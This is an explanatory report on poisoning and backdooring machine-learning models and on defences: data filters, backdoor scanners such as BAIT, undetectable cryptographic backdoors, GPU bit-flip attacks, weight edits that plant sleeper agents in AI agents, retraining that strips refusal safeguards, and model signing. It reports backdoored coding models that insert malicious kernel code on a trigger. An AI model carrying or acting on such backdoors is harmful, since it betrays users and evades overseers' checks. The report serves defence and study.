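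Cullen and colleagues add that someone who can see the certificates can skip the changes they rule out, which makes a successful change easier to find. A lender should therefore not let applicants see the certificates. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but worry that a guarantee will lead people to neglect other precautions. That danger comes from how developers describe certificates, since the proofs are valid within their limits. A lender with a certificate still has to check payslips, because the proof doesn't cover whether the information on a form is true.

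## Searching datasets and models for signs of tampering

A lender that can't prove its model is safe can still look for evidence of tampering. It can examine the loan records before training, watch how the model processes them during training, or inspect the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning into the same stages. If the lender downloaded a pretrained model, it can only inspect the finished model.

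Two rates describe how well a search for tampering works. The detection rate is the share of tampered records or models that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. Making a search more sensitive usually raises both.

### Checking records before training

The simplest search is for outliers. A program computes how many standard deviations each entry lies from the average and flags any record with an entry more than three away. If incomes followed a normal distribution, this would flag 27 in 10,000 honest borrowers. It would catch an invented borrower with an income of $5 million, but miss flipped labels and the 20 invented borrowers who bought musical instruments, because plenty of real borrowers also have weak finances.

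Duplicate and source checks compare records with one another. If the data supplier made those 20 borrowers by varying one template, a program that looks for near-identical entries would flag them. Counting loans by supplier and purpose would show that every loan for musical instruments came from the same company. These checks have no general detection rate, because their success depends on how careless the attacker was. Genuine records can also fail them, for instance if one dealer finances all the piano purchases in a town.

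A method called Deep k-NN compares each record's label with the labels of the most similar records, so a defaulter relabelled as "repaid" might stand out among similar borrowers who defaulted. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested it on a harder task, using 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, of which 500 had subtle alterations but correct labels. Depending on the attack, Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 on average. It also flagged about 187 clean images each time, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such altered images.

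SAGE, the paper's own method, starts from a few examples that an expert has already checked. For CIFAR-10 these were 20 clean images, two from each class, and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate set of photographs turns every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The program then gives each unchecked image i the score

Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>τs<sub>ij</sub></sup> g<sub>j</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>τs<sub>ij</sub></sup>,

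where s<sub>ij</sub> is its similarity to checked image j, g<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. If the two poisons have a combined weight of 3 and the 20 clean images a combined weight of 2, the score is 0.6. SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

SAGE found, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every CIFAR-10 test of attacks aimed at a single image. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but these were only 0.5% to 1% of all the clean images. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence, and in at most 5% with SAGE. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes instead of ten, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

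Having two confirmed poisons is a demanding requirement. A lender that has them already knows that someone tampered with its file, and SAGE helps it find the rest. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When the researchers drew them at random instead, the number of clean images removed rose to between 1,500 and 2,200.

### Why most alarms are false

When tampering is rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 250 documents in a set of 100 million are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones.

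| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | about 248 | 2 or 3 |
| 99,999,750 clean documents | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Only about one alarm in 400 is real. At five minutes per document, one person would need more than four working years to check them all. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 400,000.

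These false alarms matter much less if the developer deletes everything the filter flags. That removes 0.1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter with a detection rate of 50% would leave 125, uncomfortably close to the 250 that worked. Deletion can do more harm for a lender, because the unusual records that a filter flags may be the only ones the lender has for some kinds of honest borrower.

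The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the filter. An attacker could get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% by planting 25,000, or by writing documents that the filter is less likely to catch.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied poisoning attacks designed to avoid detection in models that predict a quantity, such as how much a lender will lose on a loan. Most earlier attacks on these models were designed only to cause the most damage, which tends to produce extreme records that filters catch easily. The new attack balances damage against the risk of detection.

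A simple average shows why this can work. Someone who wants to inflate the lender's average loss could add $50,000 to the losses on ten loans or $500 to the losses on 1,000 loans. Both raise the total by $500,000, but the smaller changes are much harder to spot. Altering many records isn't always much harder than altering a few. The paper points out that industrial data often comes from large numbers of identical sensors, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the others with little extra effort.

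The attack got past the leading filters even though the researchers had not designed it against any particular one. In some cases the model ended up worse with the filter than without it. One filter they discuss, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the records that the model predicts best. If the false records have already shifted the model, the records that fit badly may be genuine, and deleting them would make the model worse.

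Most of these filters also require the share of poisoned data as an input, which a real lender wouldn't know. The team's own defence, BayesClean, works without this figure. It uses a model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions, and checks each record against that uncertainty. It improves on earlier filters when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned records.

### Records that cluster apart

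A neural network converts each record into a new list of numbers at every layer. These internal representations can reveal poisoned records that look ordinary in the original data. If a network approves some borrowers because of their finances and others because of a trigger, the two groups may have different representations even though both are labeled "repaid".

One method, spectral signatures, takes all the records with the same label and finds the direction in which their representations vary most. It scores each record by its distance from the average along that direction and removes the highest-scoring ones. Activation clustering instead splits each label's records into two groups and flags the smaller group as poisoned. But clean data can also be split in two. The smaller group of loans labeled "repaid" might be 20 invented borrowers or everyone who took out a large business loan.

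Han and colleagues compared several such methods on backdoors in CIFAR-10. Each attack added a trigger to 500 training images that already had the label the attacker wanted. The first attack in the table, Narcissus, uses an optimised trigger. The two "Wicked" attacks use fixed triggers but choose carefully which images to alter. Among the detection methods, SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE looks for unusual activity across all the network's layers.

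| Defence | Narcissus success | Wicked-BadNets success | Wicked-Blended success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 90–94% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 46–55% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 93–95% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated one backdoor but had almost no effect on the other two. FLARE stopped all three, but it removed so much data that the resulting model got about half of ordinary images wrong. SAGE best balanced stopping backdoors with keeping the model accurate, but it did not solve the problem, since an attack still worked 46% of the time.

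The number of poisons found doesn't always predict whether an attack will succeed. EPIC, a method that drops isolated examples during training, discarded about 40% of the images in one set of tests but only 12% of the poisons. Deleting the same number of images at random would have removed more than three times as many poisons. Yet the attacks succeeded in only 5% to 10% of trials, about the same rate as with SAGE. A lender evaluating a filter therefore needs to measure how often attacks succeed and how much data the filter discards, as well as how many poisons it finds.

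### Searching a finished model

A lender without the training data has to look for the backdoor in the model itself. One approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early example for image classifiers, uses a set of clean images to search, for each class, for the smallest alteration that makes the model assign all the images to that class. Getting the model to label any picture a "truck" normally takes a large alteration. If a small patch is enough for one class but not for the others, the program flags that class as suspicious. On the lender's backdoored model, a similar search would find that changing the loan's purpose to "musical instruments" gets almost any application approved.

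Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise backdoored models by their weights. Researchers take models they know to be clean or backdoored and compute statistics for each one, such as the largest weight and the average weight in every layer. The classifier learns which patterns in these statistics suggest a backdoor. It then estimates the probability that a new model is backdoored, and flags the model if that probability is above a chosen cutoff, such as 50%.

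The largest test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models that the teams had never seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These were the best results for trigger inversion:

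| Kind of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, though it needs a lot of computing power. Analysing weights is much faster and works well on small models when there are clean and backdoored examples to learn from, but it becomes less reliable as models grow. It works better if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known clean one, because the detector can examine only the difference between the two.

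AUC doesn't measure how many clean models a detector will flag at a particular cutoff. The programme's evaluators checked this for the first 12 rounds, using each team's best detector and a cutoff of 50%. Depending on the round, at least half of the teams misjudged between 1% and 14% of the clean models. In several rounds, these models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean ones. A lender that trained its model to resist inflated incomes might therefore find it harder to show that the model has no backdoor.

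Some clean models also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. If nearly every cow in the training images stands on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this without having planted anything. A detector that flags this weakness gives a useful warning, even though nobody tampered with the model.

False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the competition, where backdoors are presumably rarer. In one image round, 144 of the 288 models the teams received for training had backdoors. Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, of which ten have backdoors, and its detector catches all ten but also flags 5% of the clean ones. The company would get about 60 alarms, of which about 50 would be false.

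### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for a chatbot because there are far too many possible phrases to try. BAIT, which won TrojAI's rounds on detecting backdoors in large language models, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed answer learns to follow each word of that answer with the next. If the answer is "Transfer the funds today", a model that has written "Transfer" tends to continue with "the funds today", whatever the user asked.

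BAIT takes a set of ordinary questions and tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first token of an answer. It then checks whether the model gives the same continuation with high probability for all the questions. A clean model's continuation depends more on the question. If any continuation scores above 0.9, BAIT flags the model as backdoored. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that tried to reconstruct the trigger.

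Another technique uses a linear probe, a simple classifier much like logistic regression. Researchers record a model's internal activity as it processes texts that set off a known backdoor and texts that don't, then fit the probe to tell the two apart. In TrojAI's tests, the best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. The average was 0.998 when training placed the planted answer directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it placed the answer at a random point later in the text. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer of the model for each backdoor. A lender that doesn't know the trigger would also lack the examples needed to fit the probe.

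Despite these results, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" that existing detectors can't handle. Both can be true because the competition tested a narrow kind of backdoor. The models had at most about seven billion parameters, and the planted behaviour was usually a fixed text after a fixed trigger. BAIT's search depends on a fixed answer, so it would probably miss the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which produced different gibberish each time. Researchers have also built backdoors that respond to a whole topic, such as computer science, instead of a phrase.

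Detectors may also miss weak backdoors, like the ones Hu and colleagues planted in agents. The language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all of which had perfect scores in that round, on 12 models whose backdoors had fallen short of this standard. Results varied widely, and the worst of the four did no better than guessing, though 12 models is a small sample.

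### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detectors look for traces that someone else's tampering happened to leave. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose hypothetical bank hired a dishonest company to train its loan model, proved that a backdoor need not leave any trace that a practical test could find. Let f be an honestly trained model, f̃ a backdoored one, and D any test that outputs 1 as an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if

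| Pr[D(f̃) = 1] − Pr[D(f) = 1] |

is negligible for every efficient D. The first term is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-alarm rate. A test that catches 99% of the backdoored models would therefore also flag about 99% of the clean ones. "Efficient" means that the time the test needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

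One version of the theorem applies to any model, but it assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each application as a possible signature and changes the decision if the signature is valid. Triggering the backdoor without the key would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography already depends on that assumption. However, a bank that could read the model's code might notice the signature check.

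The other version holds even if the bank has all the weights and training data, but for far fewer models. The first layer of these models consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only by hiding a pattern in the random numbers. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A similar result for another type of neural network with one hidden layer relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

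The theorem applies to a dishonest trainer who controls the code or the random numbers. It doesn't show that someone who can only alter loan records could hide a backdoor as well. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral methods can find its traces.

It also limits what anyone can learn by testing for robustness. Even if an ideal training program produced models with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could supply a model that has an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from an ideal one. Certificates from randomised smoothing don't contradict this, because they apply to the majority vote over the model's outputs on noisy copies of an input, not to the output of the delivered model itself.

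### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors from a model without having to detect them first. It uses a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a borrower's true repayment score rises in a straight line with income, and that the lender suspects the model's score for an applicant who earns $40,000. The true score at $40,000 then equals the score at $55,000 plus the score at $35,000 minus the score at $50,000, so the lender can run the model on those three ordinary incomes and calculate the score at $40,000. It repeats this with other randomly chosen incomes and combines the results, so a few wrong scores have little effect. The lender never runs the model on the suspicious application itself, where an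 attacker may control the score.

The method comes with a proof that assumes nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average. But the proof also assumes that the real outcomes closely follow a simple rule, such as a straight line, a polynomial or a small decision tree. A lender whose borrowers were that predictable could probably train a simple model itself, and according to the paper, the method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than learning from scratch.

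Adding random noise to each application can also neutralise a backdoor whose trigger makes only small changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all applications similar to a chosen one, so that most of its noisy copies also get the wrong decision. Further training often weakens backdoors that came from poisoned data, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can build any network so that further training by gradient descent doesn't change it.

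The bank could instead supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed program. That would work if the bank were only renting computing power, but it is much harder if the bank hired the company for its expertise, because then the company chooses the program.

Less theoretical repairs have had mixed results. Selective amnesia, one of the methods from TrojAI, trains a model on randomly labelled examples until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct examples. The programme scored such repairs by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success they removed by the share of ordinary performance they kept, so a perfect repair scores 1. The best methods for image classifiers scored above 0.9, but the best entry for language models in a late-2024 snapshot of the leaderboard scored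 only 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but its models then scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, as guessing would.

### Whether attackers would use undetectable backdoors

Most attackers have little reason to use cryptography as long as ordinary backdoors take little effort and often escape detection. The constructions from 2022 also have practical drawbacks. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) put the signature method into image classifiers and found that checking the signatures took considerable computing power. The method also works only if users can't inspect the model, but this is common, since many businesses reach their models only through a provider's website.

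The type of backdoor that stays hidden under full inspection of the model works only on networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the original work didn't test it on any real architecture. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) have since built it with ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. An attacker therefore doesn't need specialised tools, and the main barrier is that few people use such models.

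In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a more basic flaw in the lattice-based construction. Someone without the secret key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the ones the key provides. So although the backdoor is undetectable, it gives its owner no real advantage over other attackers.

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues gives whoever holds its key an advantage, and it covers networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The key makes it possible to change any input a lot while barely affecting the output. If the model screens applications, for example, one very different from an approved application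 could still be approved. Existing proofs that extend undetectable backdoors to language models rely on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. Theory is closer to practice for image classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other constructions from 2026 that target realistic ones.

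## Altering a finished model, and proving that a copy is unchanged

Even if an honest developer trained a model on clean data, someone can alter it before a lender uses it to decide on loans. The lender might download it from a hacked website, or run it on a computer that strangers also use. Checking whether a copy is identical to the original is much easier than checking it for a backdoor, and programmers have had tools for comparing files for decades. But the lender needs a reliable record of the original, and a match doesn't show that the original was a good model.

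### Flipped bits and compromised hardware

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits. One common format uses 16 of them: one for the sign, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction M. Together they stand for the number

±2<sup>E−15</sup> × (1 + M/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14 and M = 0. Flipping the top bit of the exponent adds 16 to E, so the weight becomes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction raises it only to about 0.5005. If this were the lender's weight for income, the lender would approve almost anyone with an income after the first flip, while the second would change hardly any decisions.

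Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges in closely packed rows. Rapidly reading one row thousands of times can drain charge from its neighbours and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced it on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Their attacker has no special privileges but shares a GPU with the victim, as cloud customers sometimes do by taking turns on one chip.

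The team found eight bits that it could flip, and used four of them to attack five well-known image classifiers. Two of the four were the top bit of a weight's exponent, and flipping either one could cut the classifiers' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet50, the most accurate of the five, fell from 80.26% to as low as 0.02%. The other two bits were in the fraction, and flipping them lowered accuracy by an average of 0.02 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts with one of the damaging bits were enough to eliminate nearly all of the average accuracy.

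Lin and colleagues' attack only reduced accuracy. A lender would probably notice within a day if this kind of sabotage made its model suddenly approve everyone. A backdoor would be harder to notice, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors by flipping bits.

The attack also worked on only one of the three GPU models tested, and only with error-correcting memory turned off. Such memory stores extra bits that let the chip repair a single flipped bit. Turning it on slowed AI programs on the vulnerable GPU by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, which the paper described as a reasonable trade-off for stopping the attack.

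That defence held for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPUs, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the first study. With so many flips, some fall close together. Error correction works on small blocks, probably of 16 bytes each. It can repair one flip in a block and detect two, but three may go undetected or cause a wrong repair. The team found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With error correction turned on, one GPU crashed about once an hour on average, and the team could also use the errors to take control of the machine. An attacker with that control could overwrite the weights directly, rather than rely on a flip landing in the right place.

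A lender can reduce the danger by not sharing its hardware. According to the 2025 paper, assigning whole GPUs to a single customer prevents one customer from tampering with another's data in this way.

Attackers can also reach the hardware by other routes. On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration, made with NVIDIA, of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) adds that traditional security tools would not detect the change. A running model depends on an operating system, graphics drivers, memory controllers and firmware, the software built into hardware. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the computer running the model is the easiest of these targets. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers,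 research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes the result as chatbots that give users faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium also warns of subtler changes, such as making a coding assistant more likely to choose unsafe software components.

Eclypsium sells protection for firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the danger. Its demonstration assumes that an intruder already has access to the machine, and such an intruder could also rewrite the lender's approvals directly. Changing the model is harder to notice, because each false approval looks like an ordinary decision by the model.

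### Retraining and editing the weights

Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes how one person there planted backdoors in five of them. Each took a single GPU and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they included malicious code in every output. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data were far less reliable. Someone who controls the last round of training doesn't have to worry about later training weakening the backdoor.

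*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports a similar demonstration from July 2026, which cost less than $100 and took about an hour. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, who teaches security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. At that price, lack of money won't stop many attackers, but they still have to get somebody to use the altered copy.

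Developers of AI agents give attackers an opportunity when they download other people's datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), an article from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how an attacker can use poisoned versions of either to hijack a coding agent, which may then run the attacker's commands on the computer where it works. If the lender used such an agent to maintain its loan software, the attacker might reach the loan records as well as the model.

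An attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model without training it. Earlier the same month, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described a backdoor that requires editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, makes an agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Microsoft also found that the most capable AI agents can identify the unusual weights that such editing leaves behind. A lender with a trusted copy of the original wouldn't need to search for unusual weights, because comparing the two files would reveal any edit.

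None of this shows that such attacks are common. Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen its editing technique in real use. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that as of July 2026 there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Semgrep also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

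### Replacing a file or a component

An attacker can publish an altered model under a name similar to the developer's, without breaking into the developer's account. AISLE mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration of this on a public site for sharing models. In 2023, its makers altered an open model from the research group EleutherAI so that it gave a false answer to a chosen question, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing.

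A model file can also contain ordinary malware, because some formats allow program code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as a first defence, but these scanners don't help with a backdoor in the weights, because there is no malicious program to find.

A model's output also depends on files other than its weights. The lender's model might come with a small file that says how to scale each entry, for example by subtracting the average income and dividing by the standard deviation. If someone changed the average in that file from $60,000 to $40,000, every applicant would appear to earn $20,000 more, even though the weights were unchanged. A language model similarly depends on a file that determines how to split text into tokens.

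### How much retraining a safeguard survives

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making weapons. When they release a model's weights, other people can try to undo that training. Researchers measure how well a safeguard resists this by retraining the model and comparing its behaviour before and after.

In the terms of the four-part definition, the target is the model's behaviour on dangerous requests, and the modifier is further training. The domain is whatever an attacker can do within a budget b of training steps, examples and computing power. If H(w) is how harmful a model with weights w is, U(w) is its general ability, and w<sub>0</sub> are the released weights, the worst outcome within the budget is

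R(b) = max H(w), over all w that the attacker can reach within b and for which U(w) ≥ 0.9 U(w<sub>0</sub>).

The safeguard is robust up to b if R(b) stays below a stated limit. As with any test based on attacks, the measured R(b) may be too low.

The condition on U excludes attacks that ruin the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that some models looked very harmful after retraining but had lost most of their ability. One, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model in that state may comply with any request, but its answers would probably be of little use.

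*TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly a model answers dangerous requests. Every model, including five with special defences, reached at least 0.74 under some attack. In a smaller test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version. These results suggest that larger models are no harder to retrain, though the researchers tested only two models above eight billion parameters.

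Fine-tuning models even on harmless data made them more willing to answer dangerous requests. A lender that fine-tunes a chatbot to answer its customers' questions could therefore weaken the chatbot's safeguards by accident, and should retest them afterwards.

Several teams have tried to train models whose safeguards survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced a method called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the model so that this retraining achieves less. The paper reports that TAR was the first method to withstand the attacks its authors tried.

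Later tests were less favourable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another method and found that small changes to the attack, even a different random seed, could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that TAR's developers had released. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Eight points of that gap came from wrongly formatted answers and the rest from wrong answers. When the researchers applied TAR to three models themselves, it reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

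Developers often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but the best last only several hundred in other teams' tests, according to a 2025 review that Hossain and colleagues cite. Early defences against adversarial examples also did worse in outside tests than in their developers' own.

A safeguard that fails against a strong attack can still be useful against a weaker one. *TamperBench* also tested attacks limited to 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned for this attack, reduced the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the scores with Booster remained at 0.82 or higher. Booster could therefore help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, because the company can limit the number of steps and screen the data. It doesn't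 help once the weights are public, since nobody can limit what people do with their own copies.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model looks more promising. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. The filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

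However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the request, for instance by pasting in a research paper. Filtering is also better suited to removing knowledge than to preventing harmful behaviour, because a model doesn't need rare facts to write an insulting message. The 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the models, and *TamperBench* didn't test this type of safeguard. An outside test would be useful, since such tests cast doubt on earlier claims.

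### From a hash to a signed history

A lender can check that a model is exactly as its maker released it without knowing what an attacker might have done. The first tool is a cryptographic hash, the short code that some image datasets publish for each picture. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one "defaulted" to "repaid" in the loan file would change about half of those bits. An attacker would need around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, to make a tampered file with the same hash as a given original, far more than any computer could make.

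A hash only helps if the lender gets it from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Someone who breaks into a download site and replaces the model can also replace the hash on the same page.

A digital signature solves this problem, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The maker keeps that key, sk, and publishes a matching one, pk. To sign a file, the maker computes

s = Sign(sk, hash of the file)

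and publishes s along with the file. The lender computes the hash of its own copy and runs a program that uses pk to check whether s matches it. A model usually consists of many files, so the maker lists the hash of each one and signs the list. If the list includes the scaling file, changing the average income in it also makes the check fail.

The lender still has to know whose key it is using to check the signature, because the account with the missing letter could have validly signed its altered model with its own key. Some signing systems tie each signature to a verified account and record it in a public log, so that makers can look for signatures they didn't issue. Someone who steals a maker's secret key can sign anything with it until the maker finds out and withdraws the key. An old version's signature also stays valid after the maker discovers a flaw in that version, so the lender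 has to check the version as well.

If the lender checks a file only when downloading it, an employee could later alter the stored copy without being detected. The program that runs the model should therefore repeat the check each time it loads the weights, and should not start if the check fails. The check should happen before the program opens the file, because opening it might run malicious code.

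| What happened | Does a signature check on loading catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced the model on the download site | Yes |
| An employee retrained or edited the stored copy | Yes |
| A similarly named account signed an altered model | Only if the lender uses the real maker's key |
| Someone changed the scaling file | Only if the signature covers that file |
| A bit flipped in memory after loading | No |
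| Someone poisoned the loan records before training | No |

To catch flipped bits, the lender would have to check the weights again while the model is running. Researchers have proposed doing this with checksums, simpler codes that also change when the data does. But an intruder who controls the whole machine could tamper with the checking program as well.

A signature on the finished model doesn't cover what happened before the maker signed it. To document those earlier steps, the maker can keep a signed provenance record, which lists each step with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The lender's record might begin with the data supplier's signature on the 10,000 loans. The next entry, from the training program, would give the program's version and settings, along with hashes of the records it used and the resulting weights.

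Suppose an insider relabels a few dozen loans after the supplier delivers them. The hash of the training data will no longer match the hash that the supplier signed, so anyone who compares the two entries will see that the file changed. The change may be innocent, such as a clerk correcting misspelled names, so each deliberate change needs its own entry. The record is also only as reliable as the people and programs that write it, because a signature proves who made an entry but not that the entry is true.

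A simpler record is an inventory of the datasets, pretrained models, and software libraries that went into a system, ideally with their versions and hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, now have fields for models and datasets. An inventory speeds up the response to tampering but doesn't prevent it. If the supplier discovers next year that 20 of the borrowers in its file never existed, the lender can look up every model that used the file and retrain it without the false records.

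### Who signs models today

Tools for proving that a copy is unchanged exist, but people don't use them consistently. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a standard tool for signing models. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models. Hashes are more common than signatures for datasets, but four of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined lack even hashes.

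In July 2026 Semgrep still described provenance standards and independent auditors as urgent needs. The company argues that a specialist can take apart a compiled program and eventually work out what it does, but nobody can do the same with a large model's weights. It concludes that users have to rely on knowing where a model came from.

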